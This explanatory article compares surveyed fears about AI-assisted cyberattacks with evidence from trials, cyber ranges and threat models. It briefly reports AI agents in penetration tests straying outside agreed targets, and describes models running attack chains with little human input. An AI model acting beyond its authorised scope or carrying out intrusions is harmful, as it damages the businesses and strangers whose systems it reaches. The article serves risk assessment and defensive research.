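# Perceived and demonstrated cybersecurity risks of general-purpose language models

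## What counts as a perceived and a demonstrated cyber risk

General-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write software, carry out tasks on a computer and produce text that reads as if a person wrote it. Attackers can use these abilities to break into computer systems or deceive the people who use those systems. Security professionals, officials and researchers disagree about how much danger this adds.

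The disagreement was plain in May 2026. Reuters' *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) reported that officials in several countries had met banks to discuss Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic had developed and was holding back from general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) had warned that the fallout from the spread of AI hacking abilities "could be severe". On 28 May, the research organisation RAND published a randomised trial by Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), in which 157 people attempted hacking exercises, half of them with help from AI models. Most of the estimated gains from that help were too small to tell apart from chance.

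The warning and the trial could both be sound. The trial tested 2025 chatbots used by people below expert level, while the warning concerned a newer model working largely by itself on flaws that nobody had found before. We can't judge whether people worry too much or too little without knowing which of several risks they are worried about, and at what date.

### Language models and agents

Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and computer code. When a prediction is off, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, and after a vast number of these corrections the model can continue almost any text plausibly. Further training teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" to distinguish systems that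 can perform many kinds of task from software made for one function. A model's skill at hacking is largely a by-product of its skill at programming.

A chatbot only returns text. If it suggests a command, a person has to run it and type any error message back in. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, by software that runs what the model writes and feeds the result back to it. This loop can continue for hundreds of steps with little human input. This difference matters for security because a beginner with a chatbot still has to do the part of the work that beginners find hard.

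Three abilities are at issue, and each has an everyday use close to its criminal one.

- **Writing code.** Programmers use models to draft and correct software; some of the studies that Bengio and colleagues review found developers finishing certain tasks 20 to 30 per cent faster. The ransomware group FunkSec, whose trade is locking victims' files and demanding payment, acknowledged making parts of its tools with AI, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from a Washington think tank.
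- **Automating tasks.** An office worker might have an agent compare suppliers and place an order. In a breach of nine Mexican government agencies, CSIS reports, a single operator used Claude Code (Anthropic's programming agent) and ChatGPT to automate the scouting of hundreds of servers, while still directing every stage.
- **Producing human-like text.** Someone writing in a second language can ask a model to polish a letter to a landlord. Members of the ransomware group Black Basta discussed using ChatGPT to draft phishing messages, which trick the reader into giving up a password or opening a harmful file.

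A request to scan a network for weak points looks much the same whether it comes from the network's owner or an attacker. Developers use guardrails (training and filters) to make models refuse harmful requests, but strict guardrails also hinder people who defend systems.

### The parts of an attack, and the exercises that imitate them

A vulnerability is a flaw that could let someone do something they should not be able to do. For example, a web shop's login form might pass whatever a visitor types straight to the shop's customer database. The definition in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary covers weak procedures as well as faulty software, so it would include a help desk that resets passwords without checking who is calling. Most AI tests use a narrower sense that covers only flaws in software.

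An exploit is working code or input that uses a software flaw. For a web shop, it could be one line of text typed into the login box that makes the database return its customer list. If the software's maker does not know about the flaw, no fix exists, and the flaw is called a zero-day. Once the maker learns of the flaw and issues a fix, it is no longer a zero-day, but the exploit still works against every shop that has not installed the fix.

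According to the engineering association IEEE, a vulnerability causes harm only if someone is able to exploit it and has a path to reach it. That path usually has many steps. A thief, for example, has to choose a shop, find a flaw, get in, move from the web server to machines that hold something valuable, avoid notice, copy the data and turn it into money. This sequence is called the attack chain, and its bottleneck is the step that most limits how many attacks succeed. Help with any other step may save the thief some time without producing many more victims.

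Companies test their defences by paying for penetration testing, an authorised attack on their own systems. These tests are slow, expensive and different every time, so researchers who want to compare models mostly use artificial exercises. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the player has to break into a deliberately weak system and retrieve a hidden string called the "flag". Scoring is easy because the player either retrieves the flag or doesn't. Security students have trained on CTF tasks for years.

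A CTF usually tests one skill. A cyber range is a simulated network on which a player can attempt a whole chain of attack steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a range called "The Last Ones" in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It has 32 steps, from a first look around a corporate network to complete control of it, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to finish them. The attacker starts inside the network, so the exercise doesn't test breaking in. There are no active defenders, and a player who sets off an alarm faces no penalty. AISI concluded that a model that succeeded could attack small, weakly defended systems, but that the test didn't show how it would do against well-defended ones.

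### Capability, uplift and risk

Capability is what a model can do in a test, regardless of who might use it. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. Risk also depends on how often attacks happen outside the test and how much harm they do. Capability does not automatically lead to uplift, or uplift to risk, though people often argue as if it did.

After their trial, the RAND team gave the same hacking challenges to Claude Code, running models available to the public in April 2026. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than 20 dollars in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people intervened only to deal with hung processes. This is very clear evidence of capability.

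Uplift is a comparison between a group of people who use a model and a group who don't, so a test of the model's capability alone does not measure it. For example, if 5 in 100 novices finish a task unaided and 85 finish it with an agent, while for professionals the figures are 90 and 95, the same agent adds 80 percentage points for novices and 5 for professionals. The choice of scale also matters, since a rise from 1 success in 100 to 3 in 100 can correctly be described as a gain of two percentage points or as a tripling. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as a main term because the label does not specify the study's design, the quantity it estimates, or the direction of the effect.

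Sperisen and colleagues compared agents with earlier participants, nearly all of whom had failed the harder challenges even with chatbots and eight hours. It is reasonable to infer that a novice who hands the work to an agent would now do far better, but the study did not test this by giving agents to a random half of a new group. A model may also provide uplift on a challenge it would fail alone, for example by explaining an error message and getting a beginner past the first obstacle. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that a model's accuracy on its own did not reliably predict how well people performed with it.

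Risk is further off again. NIST's definition, which ND-ISAC, a body through which US defence firms share threat information, repeats in its own glossary, makes risk a function of how likely an event is and how much damage it would do. For cyberattacks a simple version is:

expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

In a made-up example, 1,000 attackers each make 10 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and each success causes 50,000 dollars of harm, so the total harm is 5 million dollars a year. If an agent doubles the chance of success, the harm doubles. If it lets each attacker make ten times as many attempts, the harm rises tenfold, even though each attempt is no more likely to work. Solving a puzzle that real attackers never face doesn't change the harm. Defenders can also use the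 agent to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them, which could reduce the harm. Sperisen and colleagues note that tests of attack alone leave this out.

The security practitioner Sanabria (2026) argues in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that real attacks are much simpler than most capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, because criminals want easy money, not a test of their skill. They can keep using flaws that are years old, and Sanabria had seen no rise in the use of previously unknown flaws (zero-days) by September 2026. If that is right, a model's skill at finding unknown flaws adds little to opportunistic crime for now, though it could matter a great deal to a state that wants to get into one well-protected target. A test score cannot be turned into an estimate of harm without a threat model, which states who attacks what, by which steps, and what limits them. *Toward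 Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) works through several threat models. With the AI of its time, the largest estimated increase in risk was in a phishing scenario, where the attacker needs only modest technical skill.

### Why worry and evidence are hard to compare

Perceived risk is what people say in surveys, warnings and forecasts about how likely or harmful AI-assisted cyberattacks are. Demonstrated risk is what tests, trials or records of real attacks have shown about them. People often report both as percentages, which makes them look more comparable than they are.

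Surveys typically report the share of respondents who are worried. Two people can tick "very concerned" while one is thinking of more convincing scam emails next month and the other of a power cut in the next decade. Neither has given a probability, a period or a threat model, so no test could show either answer to be wrong.

Test results are precise, but they measure something narrow. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at cyber tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's collection and the model works under a fixed limit on how much text it may process. The success rate is higher without that limit, and nobody knows what it would be against a defender.

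Incident records count events, but it is hard to determine what role AI played in them. CSIS cites a figure from the security company CrowdStrike that attacks by adversaries who use AI rose 89 per cent from 2024 to 2025. Some of those adversaries would have attacked anyway, and most of the attacks relied on existing methods. Bengio and colleagues point out that a rising count may also reflect better detection, and they judge that incident reports rarely allow anyone to say with confidence that AI was the cause. Incident records can also undercount AI use, because a phishing email written by a model may carry no trace of it and investigators then record it as an ordinary one.

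Users' own reports do not reliably show how much a model helped them. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which experienced programmers believed that AI was speeding them up on complex coding tasks when it was slowing them down by 19 per cent. Hackers' and defenders' accounts of a model's help deserve the same caution.

It is fairest to judge each belief by the kind of evidence that matches it. The claim that a model can find unknown flaws in major operating systems is about capability, and tests can settle it. Whether amateurs become dangerous is a question about uplift, which requires trials with people. A forecast that banks will suffer more break-ins this year is about risk, and only records of attacks can confirm it. Much of the dispute over Mythos mixed these kinds of claim. Isaac Evans, who heads the software security firm Semgrep, agreed about the model's capability but disagreed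 about the risk. He told Reuters that the model was "a real technical advance" but that the official response went beyond what anyone knew about its effects in the field.

### Errors in both directions, and their dates

People overestimate a cyber risk when they expect more capability, uplift or harm than the evidence for that period supports, and underestimate it when they expect less. One person can do both at once, by expecting a disaster within weeks but only slow improvement in the models. A year with little harm after a warning is weak evidence of an overestimate if the warning led people to repair their systems.

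Reassuring assessments of AI cyber capabilities quickly become outdated. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, AISI reported that the model had completed all 32 steps of the cyber range "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. The range had no defenders, so the result does not fully overturn the earlier judgement, but it weakens it considerably. AISI had also underestimated the pace of progress. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded that trend.

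Tests become outdated, as estimates do. A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them, and after that it may not show further progress. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten the most difficult cyber range AISI had built. In September, security experts interviewed for *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) had argued that established security controls could manage the threat from AI agents. The range result does not refute them, since their claim was about defended systems, but it makes tests with defenders more urgent.

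Each side of a comparison therefore needs a date, and the publication date is often the wrong one. The RAND trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and was published at the end of May, four weeks before the follow-up with agents. Anyone who cited the trial that June as evidence about current tools was describing chatbots about ten months old. Surveys lag too, because respondents judge "AI" by whatever they last used or read about, which may predate the questionnaire.

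## Surveys of what security professionals and the public believe

In 2025 CyberCube, a company that models cyber losses for insurers, and the reinsurer Munich Re surveyed nearly 100 cybersecurity professionals about systemic risks, events that could affect many organisations at once. The insurance magazine Carrier Management reported that respondents ranked internet-connected devices first and large language models second among the most immediate emerging risks. They expected artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system able to match people at any intellectual task, to become a greater concern in five or more years.

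The sponsors wanted expert judgement because insurers have little or no data on some kinds of disaster. The survey is therefore evidence of perceived risk rather than demonstrated risk. The sponsors described a fairly specific danger, in which attackers use a language model to plan break-ins and to write convincing personal messages in bulk, which used to take laborious research. Ethan Spangler, CyberCube's lead economist, said the attackers were people using these tools "to enhance their own abilities".

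The same professionals gave numerical answers about ordinary malware. Most would not be surprised by another outbreak like WannaCry, which spread to 200,000 computers in 2017. A global infection rate of 10 per cent would surprise them, and 25 per cent would shock them. For language models, Carrier Management reports only a ranking, which no later event could contradict.

### Attacks made with AI, and accidents with a company's own AI

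Larger surveys also put AI near the top, and respondents usually fear deception in particular. Shortly before 2026 began, ISACA, a professional association for people who work in security, audit and IT governance, polled 2,963 of them about the year ahead. AI-driven social engineering, in which an attacker tricks someone into handing over access or money, was expected to be a top threat to their organisation by 63 per cent, followed by ransomware at 54 per cent. Respondents could evidently pick several threats, so 63 per cent is not the share who ranked AI-driven deception first. Asked what would keep them up at night, 59 per cent chose "AI-driven cyber threats and deepfakes", which combines faked videos with every other kind of AI-assisted attack.

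ISC2 (2026), a body that certifies security professionals, surveyed 16,029 people worldwide for its 2025 workforce study. Of these, 51 per cent named AI-powered social engineering as one of the biggest challenges of the past 12 months, and 57 per cent expected it to be one over the next two years. It topped both lists in the first year that ISC2 offered it as an answer. In 2024 the top expected challenge was the risks of emerging technologies, which grouped AI with blockchain, virtual reality and quantum computing. These results don't show how much worry grew, because some of the people who chose the new answer had probably worried about AI-written scams the year before but had no specific answer for it.

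ISC2 also showed respondents a list of technologies and asked which would do most to help security and which would do most to harm it. AI came first on both questions, with 41 per cent for help and 52 per cent for harm, up from 36 and 48 per cent in 2024. Quoting only the harm figure gives the false impression that the profession simply fears AI, when it expects AI to help both attackers and defenders.

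A survey from 2024 has a more serious wording problem. HackerOne, a company that organises hackers to look for flaws in its clients' systems, surveyed 500 security professionals. According to Security Boulevard's *Security Professionals Cite AI as Top Security Risk*, 48 per cent of them identified AI as the most significant security risk facing their organisation. Their leading worries were leaked training data (35 per cent), unauthorised use of AI by their own staff (33 per cent) and outsiders hacking AI models (32 per cent). All three concern AI that the organisation itself owns or uses, rather than criminals' use of AI. Although 58 per cent thought AI might fuel an arms race with criminals, the 48 per cent figure doesn't measure how many respondents ranked AI-assisted attacks first.

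The same ambiguity affects a much-quoted figure from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), produced with the consultancy Accenture. The report draws on a survey of 804 people in 92 countries, about two-thirds of them senior executives, conducted between 25 August and 1 October 2025. The survey asked whether each of seven risks had increased, decreased or stayed the same over the past year. For "AI vulnerabilities", 87 per cent of respondents chose "increased", compared with 77 per cent for cyber-enabled fraud and phishing. The Forum states that 87 per cent identified AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk, but the question did not measure how fast a risk had grown. A risk that everyone thought had grown slightly would score 100 per cent, while one that half the respondents thought had tripled and the rest thought unchanged would score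 50 per cent.

Respondents may also have interpreted "AI vulnerabilities" differently. The Forum presents the figure in its discussion of the security of AI systems, which suggests that the term refers to flaws in the AI tools companies use, but some respondents may have been thinking of ordinary software flaws that attackers find with AI.

Another of the Forum's questions did separate the two meanings, by asking which security issue related to generative AI concerned people most. In the World Economic Forum's 2026 edition, 34 per cent chose data leaks and 29 per cent chose the growing capabilities of attackers. A year earlier, 22 per cent had chosen leaks and 47 per cent attackers. The 18-point fall in the share choosing attackers is too large to be due to chance, but the respondents had also changed. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) had only 321 qualified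 participants, and a different mix of countries or jobs could account for some of the shift. Because each person named only their greatest concern, worry about leaks could also have overtaken worry about attackers without the latter falling. The 2026 edition's answers came about six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so they are a poor guide to opinion since.

### Executives, security staff and the public

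The Forum found that chief executives and chief information security officers ranked the risks to their organisations differently. The 105 chief executives put fraud and phishing first, AI vulnerabilities second and the exploitation of software flaws third. As in the previous year, the 316 security officers put ransomware first and disruption of suppliers second. They put software flaws third, and AI vulnerabilities were not in their top three.

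One explanation, close to the Forum's own, is that chief executives respond to what is new and to direct financial loss, while heads of security respond to the attacks that stop their organisations from working. But the result doesn't show that heads of security dismiss AI-assisted attacks. A respondent who feared that attackers would use a model to prepare a ransomware attack would have ticked "ransomware". The ISACA and ISC2 surveys listed AI-driven deception as a separate answer, and it came top in both. Much of the apparent disagreement between heads of security and the wider profession may therefore be due to differences in the answers they could choose from.

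Among the chief executives the Forum surveyed, those who considered their organisations highly resilient ranked AI vulnerabilities first, while those who called their resilience insufficient ranked them fourth. The Forum suggests that resilient organisations are more attuned to new risks. A simpler explanation is that companies with weak defences still have to worry about older threats. Ransomware ranked second for the less resilient group and fifth for the other. Both groups are also very small. Percentages elsewhere in the Forum's report are consistent with 27 chief executives in the highly resilient group and 16 in the less resilient one, so a few different answers could have reordered either list.

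None of these surveys sampled the general public, so they can't show whether ordinary people worry more than professionals do. The Forum writes that cyber-enabled fraud is threatening "CEOs and households alike", and cites the 73 per cent of its respondents who said that they or someone in their professional or personal network had been affected in the past year. But those respondents were executives and specialists, and asking about a person's whole network produces high numbers. If 2 per cent of people fell victim to fraud each year, independently of one another, someone with 50 acquaintances would have a 64 per cent chance of knowing at least one victim. The question also covered fraud of every kind, whether or not the fraudster used AI.

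### Worry compared with reported attacks

In the 2026 edition of ISACA's annual State of Cybersecurity survey, 35 per cent of about 1,800 respondents around the world said that attacks on their organisation had increased compared with the year before, according to Information Age's *AI attacks driving cybersecurity workers to the brink* (2026). The share was the same in 2025, down from 38 per cent in 2024 (ISACA, 2025). Concern still grew between 2025 and 2026, as the proportion of respondents who blamed job stress on an increasingly complex threat landscape rose from 63 to 71 per cent.

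The number of attacks may have kept rising even though the survey figure did not, because the question is about change. If a third of organisations saw an increase every year and the others saw no change, the total would rise while the survey figure stayed the same. The results also don't support the magazine's headline about AI, because a "complex" threat landscape includes much besides AI.

Most organisations have done little to prepare. Mascellino (2026), in *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*, reports from the same survey that 71 per cent had never rehearsed their response to an AI-related incident, which includes both AI-enabled phishing and leaks through the organisation's own tools. Only 3 per cent had mature written procedures. Lack of staff and money is at least as likely a reason as people being less worried than they tell pollsters, since 56 per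 cent of the European respondents said their teams were understaffed and 55 per cent said they were underfunded.

In an ISACA poll of 681 professionals in Europe in February 2026, 35 per cent could not say whether an AI-powered attack had hit their organisation. The other 65 per cent may not have known either, because people can seldom tell from a phishing message how it was written. In the same poll, 71 per cent said that AI-powered phishing and social engineering had become harder to spot. They could judge only from the messages they had noticed, and had to guess which of those AI had written.

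The February poll also shows how much answers depend on the breadth of the question. When asked about the risks of AI in general, 87 per cent of respondents named misinformation and disinformation, 75 per cent named violations of privacy, and 60 per cent named social engineering, which had been the top cyber threat in ISACA's earlier poll.

### What people who use the tools think of them

Most of these surveys collect opinions about other people's use of AI. Penetration testers, however, can judge from their own work how well a model handles the tasks a criminal would give it. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience (median three years). In the previous 12 months, 95 per cent had used tools based on language models for this work. Most of these users relied on agents, and fewer than one in ten worked mainly through a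 chatbot.

For each activity in a test, Yu and colleagues asked respondents separately how often they used a model and how independently a model could work. The first figure in the table is the share of respondents who used a model in more than about a quarter of cases. The second is the share who thought a model could complete the activity alone or with limited human checking.

| Activity | Used a model regularly | Thought it could work nearly alone |
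|---|---|---|
| Analysing vulnerabilities and choosing a line of attack | 92.9% | 44.2% |
| Post-exploitation: extending an attack after the first break-in | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Verifying a vulnerability and its impact | 79.5% | 36.8% |

Inexperience with the tools doesn't explain the gap, since 57 per cent of the 77 people who frequently used models for post-exploitation still said that a human had to share the key decisions or do most of the work. The two columns are consistent, because people use plenty of tools that can't work alone. The second column is still not reassuring, because well over a third of people with hands-on experience believed that a model could manage each of these activities with little or no help. Of the 159 testers who used models, 40 per cent listed poor handling of complex environments among their most frequent problems, and 37 per cent listed misreading the environment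 or the right direction of attack.

The survey also asked whether humans should stay involved if the tools were technically able to carry out an entire test by themselves, and 85 per cent said yes. Because the question assumed the tools were capable, this result is not evidence that respondents doubted their capability. The most common reason, given by 65.5 per cent of those in favour, was control of risk and safety boundaries. A tester who strays outside the agreed targets may disrupt a client's business or break into a stranger's system. Among testers who set a goal and let the model plan the rest, 43 per cent named this kind of straying as a frequent problem, more than named any other. Criminals have no agreed boundary to respect, so this reason for keeping a human in charge would restrain them much less. The testers' second reason, the need to check results, applies to criminals too,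 though they lose little by trying something that doesn't work.

Yu and colleagues recruited volunteers through security communities and personal contacts, which probably attracted people already interested in the tools. About 96 per cent of the responses came from internet addresses in mainland China, where the available models and the rules differ from those elsewhere. The team examined performance separately, in a trial with 40 participants.

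Defenders have similar reservations about the models they use. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, analysed 892 posts from cybersecurity forums on Reddit, written between December 2022 and September 2025. The posts concern work in security operations centres, where analysts watch for alerts and respond to intrusions. Posts were mostly positive about what the tools could do (174 positive, 97 negative) and about speed and saved effort (54 positive, 10 negative), but mostly negative about reliability (3 positive, 55 negative) and the ability to work without supervision (6 positive, 41 negative).

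The complaints came mostly from experience using the tools. One analyst described a tool that invented a description of malware that did not exist. One team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting a model as dealing with incidents. Other posters reported successes, including an analyst whose first assessment of an alert now took under 2 minutes, down from about 45. Many posters distrusted vendors' promises, and 20 posts each described an organisation that had evaluated a product and decided against it. Only 5 posts described handing a whole class of routine work to a model.

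These counts are of posts, not people, and nobody can verify the posters' jobs. Reddit users also tend to follow new technology more closely than others in the profession. The subject of a post affects its tone, because people seldom post to say that a tool worked reliably. The latest posts were eleven months old when the study appeared in August 2026, and attitudes had been changing. Among posts that revealed whether the writer had adopted such tools, the share describing active use rose from 27 per cent in the year ending September 2024 to 58 per cent the following year.

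A later survey suggests that professionals remained cautious about AI after it came into everyday use. For *Rethinking AI's Impact on Cybersecurity Roles*, ISC2 (2026) surveyed professionals who work with AI. It found that 82 per cent thought it very important to establish when to trust AI's output, and 80 per cent thought it very important to know when to overrule it. Respondents were split almost evenly on whether AI had reduced, increased or not changed the amount of hands-on work they did.

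Practitioners' frustration is good evidence about the tools they had used, for the jobs they had given them, but weaker evidence about how useful attackers find the models. Errors have different consequences for the two groups. A defender who wrongly dismisses one alert may miss a break-in, while an attacker whose tool fails against nine companies can still profit from the tenth.

### Sponsors, samples and missing probabilities

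Many of the organisations that pay for these surveys sell related products or services. Darktrace, which sells products that use AI to detect attacks, surveyed more than 1,500 professionals for its *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). It reports that 87 per cent of security leaders say AI is significantly increasing the number of threats that need attention, and that 96 per cent say defensive AI significantly improves their capabilities. Both answers suit Darktrace's commercial interests, which is a reason for caution but doesn't prove them wrong. The headline of an article about the survey, that 87 per cent "are seeing more AI-driven threats", presents an opinion about a trend as an observation that respondents may have had no means of making. Professional bodies have interests too. ISACA ended its announcement of the February poll by recommending its own qualification in AI risk.

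Large samples do not correct for self-selection. The usual margin of error for a percentage near 50 is about plus or minus 10 points with a random sample of 100 people and less than 1 point with 16,029, but these margins apply only if participants were selected at random. People who are anxious or enthusiastic about AI are more likely to open a questionnaire with AI in the title, and adding more such volunteers would only make the biased figure look more precise. Comparisons between editions of the same survey are somewhat safer if the wording, list of answers and mix of respondents stay the same. However, ISC2's list changed between 2024 and 2025, and the Forum's sample more than doubled.

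Of the surveys, ISACA's come closest to asking for a forecast that events could confirm or refute. In its 2025 survey, 43 per cent of respondents thought an attack on their organisation was likely or very likely in the next year, and Mascellino reports that 54 per cent of European respondents expected one in the 2026 edition. Each figure is the share of people whose private estimate passed some threshold, not a probability, and "likely" might mean 55 per cent to one person and 90 to another. The results published a year later cover whether attacks had increased, not whether one had occurred, so they can't be used to check the forecast. Neither question was specific to attacks that used AI.

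A standard way to check such beliefs in forecasting is to ask each person for the probability that a defined event will happen by a fixed date, for example that their company will report a break-in to its regulator within 12 months. The forecaster's error is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 60 per cent scores 0.16 if the break-in occurs and 0.36 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Collecting and scoring many such forecasts would show whether chief executives or their heads of security had the better judgement, and whether either group had overestimated the risk. None of the published results above are scored forecasts of this kind.

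## Threat models that connect a model's skills to expected harm

An analyst who builds a threat model has to explain how an AI-assisted attack would happen and estimate how much the AI model would change each step. Poll respondents can call such attacks likely without explaining any of this. The analyst needs both the explanation and the estimates to get from "the model can write exploits" to an estimate of how much more harm to expect.

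Several companies test their systems for skills such as finding vulnerabilities, but few published threat models explain how those skills might cause harm, according to *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published in July 2026 by the AI policy research organisation GovAI.

### Attackers, targets and steps

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, from the AI risk organisation SaferAI, ranks attackers on RAND's five-level scale, which runs from hobbyists at level 1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5. The SaferAI team combined these levels with targets and methods, dropped unrealistic or rare combinations, and kept nine scenarios. In one, a hobbyist sends phishing emails that appear to come from a business contact. In another, a level 3 attacker breaks into a small company through an internet-facing application,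 then copies and encrypts its files. In a third, a level 5 attacker steals secrets using malware that keeps changing its form.

The bottleneck in an attack depends on the attacker. A novice may be unable to write an exploit, so a model that writes one removes the main obstacle. A criminal group can buy an exploit, and its harder problem may be turning access into money. Researchers at Cambridge argue that coding skill is not the bottleneck in high-volume crime. A state already employs people who find zero-days, so the same model may mainly save them time.

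Expected harm also depends on the target. A study of the US power grid in GovAI's *Threat Modeling* series describes a catastrophic attack as one that blacks out around 100 million people for about a week. That would be roughly ten thousand times more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. A model that helps someone break into an electricity company's office network therefore provides only a small part of what such an attack requires.

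### A worked example

With the steps written out, the formula for expected harm becomes:

expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) × damage per success

Each p is the chance that a step succeeds, given that all the earlier steps have succeeded. Without that condition, multiplying the chances can give the wrong result. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of two steps 90 per cent of the time, while the rest pass each step 10 per cent of the time. Each step's average is 50 per cent, and multiplying the averages gives 25 per cent. The correct chance of passing both steps is 41 per cent, because most of the attackers who reach the second step are skilled.

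In a made-up example, 200 criminal groups each attack 50 small companies a year, for a total of 10,000 attempts. To succeed, a group must find a suitable company (probability 0.9), get in (0.1), reach the machines that hold valuable files (0.5), and copy and encrypt those files before anyone intervenes (0.2). Each success causes $100,000 in damage.

| What changes | Chance that every step succeeds | Successes per year | Harm per year (million dollars) |
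|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.009 | 90 | 9 |
| AI triples the chance of getting in | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.027 | 270 | 27 |
| AI makes the choice of company perfect | 1.0 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.010 | 100 | 10 |
| AI makes attempts ten times cheaper | 0.009, with 100,000 attempts | 900 | 90 |
| AI triples the chance of getting in, and defenders catch intruders sooner | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0054 | 54 | 5.4 |

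Tripling any one of the probabilities would triple the harm, but only a probability of one third or less can triple. Attackers already succeed in finding a company nine times in ten, so perfect help with that step would add only 11 per cent. They get in only one time in ten, which makes that step the bottleneck. Once AI has raised the probability of getting in to 0.3, the last step (0.2) becomes the weakest, and further progress on break-ins matters less than before.

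The row with cheaper attempts assumes that the groups spend as much as before and find ten times as many suitable companies. They might instead keep the savings, or run short of people to handle the extra victims. But cheaper attacks could attract newcomers, which would also increase the number of attackers.

In the last row, defenders cut the third step from 0.5 to 0.1, which more than cancels the attackers' gain. If attempts also become ten times cheaper, harm rises again, to $54 million. Defenders can use AI too, but the Bank for International Settlements bulletin *A Mythos moment?* (2026) warns that the costs "are asymmetric and may favour attackers".

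Some attacks can succeed by more than one route, so simply multiplying the probabilities of each step would understate their chance of success. If a group can get in through either a phishing email or unpatched software, and each works independently 10 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 per cent. Closing one route completely would still leave a 10 per cent chance of getting in through the other.

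### Steps that cost attackers the most

An analyst can also look for the steps that cost attackers the most. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind took this approach in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They argue that the main danger is a collapse in costs, which would let many more people try attacks that only well-funded groups could previously afford. They propose tracking what a basket of typical attacks costs with and without AI, just as statisticians track inflation through the price of a basket of goods.

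"A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI" draws on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's records of other incidents, to select seven common types of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks. It divides each type into seven phases, from scouting the target to achieving the final goal.

Ten offensive security experts at Google then estimated the cost of repeating 13 major attacks, including WannaCry and the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. Each expert took two attacks and estimated how many days a typical Google security expert would need for each phase without AI, plus any expenses. A second expert independently estimated seven attacks and commented on the other six. The team priced labour at 500,000 dollars a year and defined a bottleneck as any phase that took at least 10 per cent of the total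 resources.

By that definition, weaponisation (building the malware or exploit) was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks and averaged 36 per cent of the cost. Reconnaissance, or scouting, was a bottleneck in seven and averaged 19 per cent. A single attack can change the averages greatly. Excluding the 2020 SolarWinds espionage operation lowers the average cost of the final phase from 525,000 dollars to 16,500 dollars.

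These shares limit how much AI could save by improving a single phase. If weaponisation became free, the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. If reconnaissance became free too, the budget would pay for 2.2 times as many. To make attempts ten times cheaper, AI would have to remove 90 per cent of the total cost, which means helping with nearly every phase. That might be possible with an agent that works through a whole attack, but not with a chatbot that only writes exploits.

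A cheap phase can still limit an attack's success. Sending a phishing email costs almost nothing, yet most such emails fail. The 13 attacks were also chosen for their exceptional impact, whereas a criminal who reuses existing malware pays very little for weaponisation. The cost shares are therefore a better guide to ambitious operations than to everyday crime.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 50 exercises matched to the bottlenecks, and judged that the model could not give attackers breakthrough abilities. It solved 40 per cent of the exercises in avoiding detection and similar skills, but only about 6 per cent of those in exploiting vulnerabilities. The framework calls for measuring how much a model saves attackers, for example in time, but success rates don't show this. The judgement also applies only to a model from early 2025.

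### From test scores to dollars

The SaferAI team calculated annual losses for each of the nine scenarios. They first estimated the harm without AI, using police, industry and government data, much of it two or three years old. They then chose two public sets of test tasks, Cybench (40 capture-the-flag tasks) and BountyBench (40 real vulnerabilities from programs that reward people for reporting flaws). A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general procedure.

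No data connects a score on these tests to success in real attacks, so the team asked experts to estimate the relationship. A typical question was how likely a particular attacker would be to complete a particular step against a particular target, with access to a model that could solve tasks up to a stated difficulty. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by experienced forecasters and privately gave a second set of answers.

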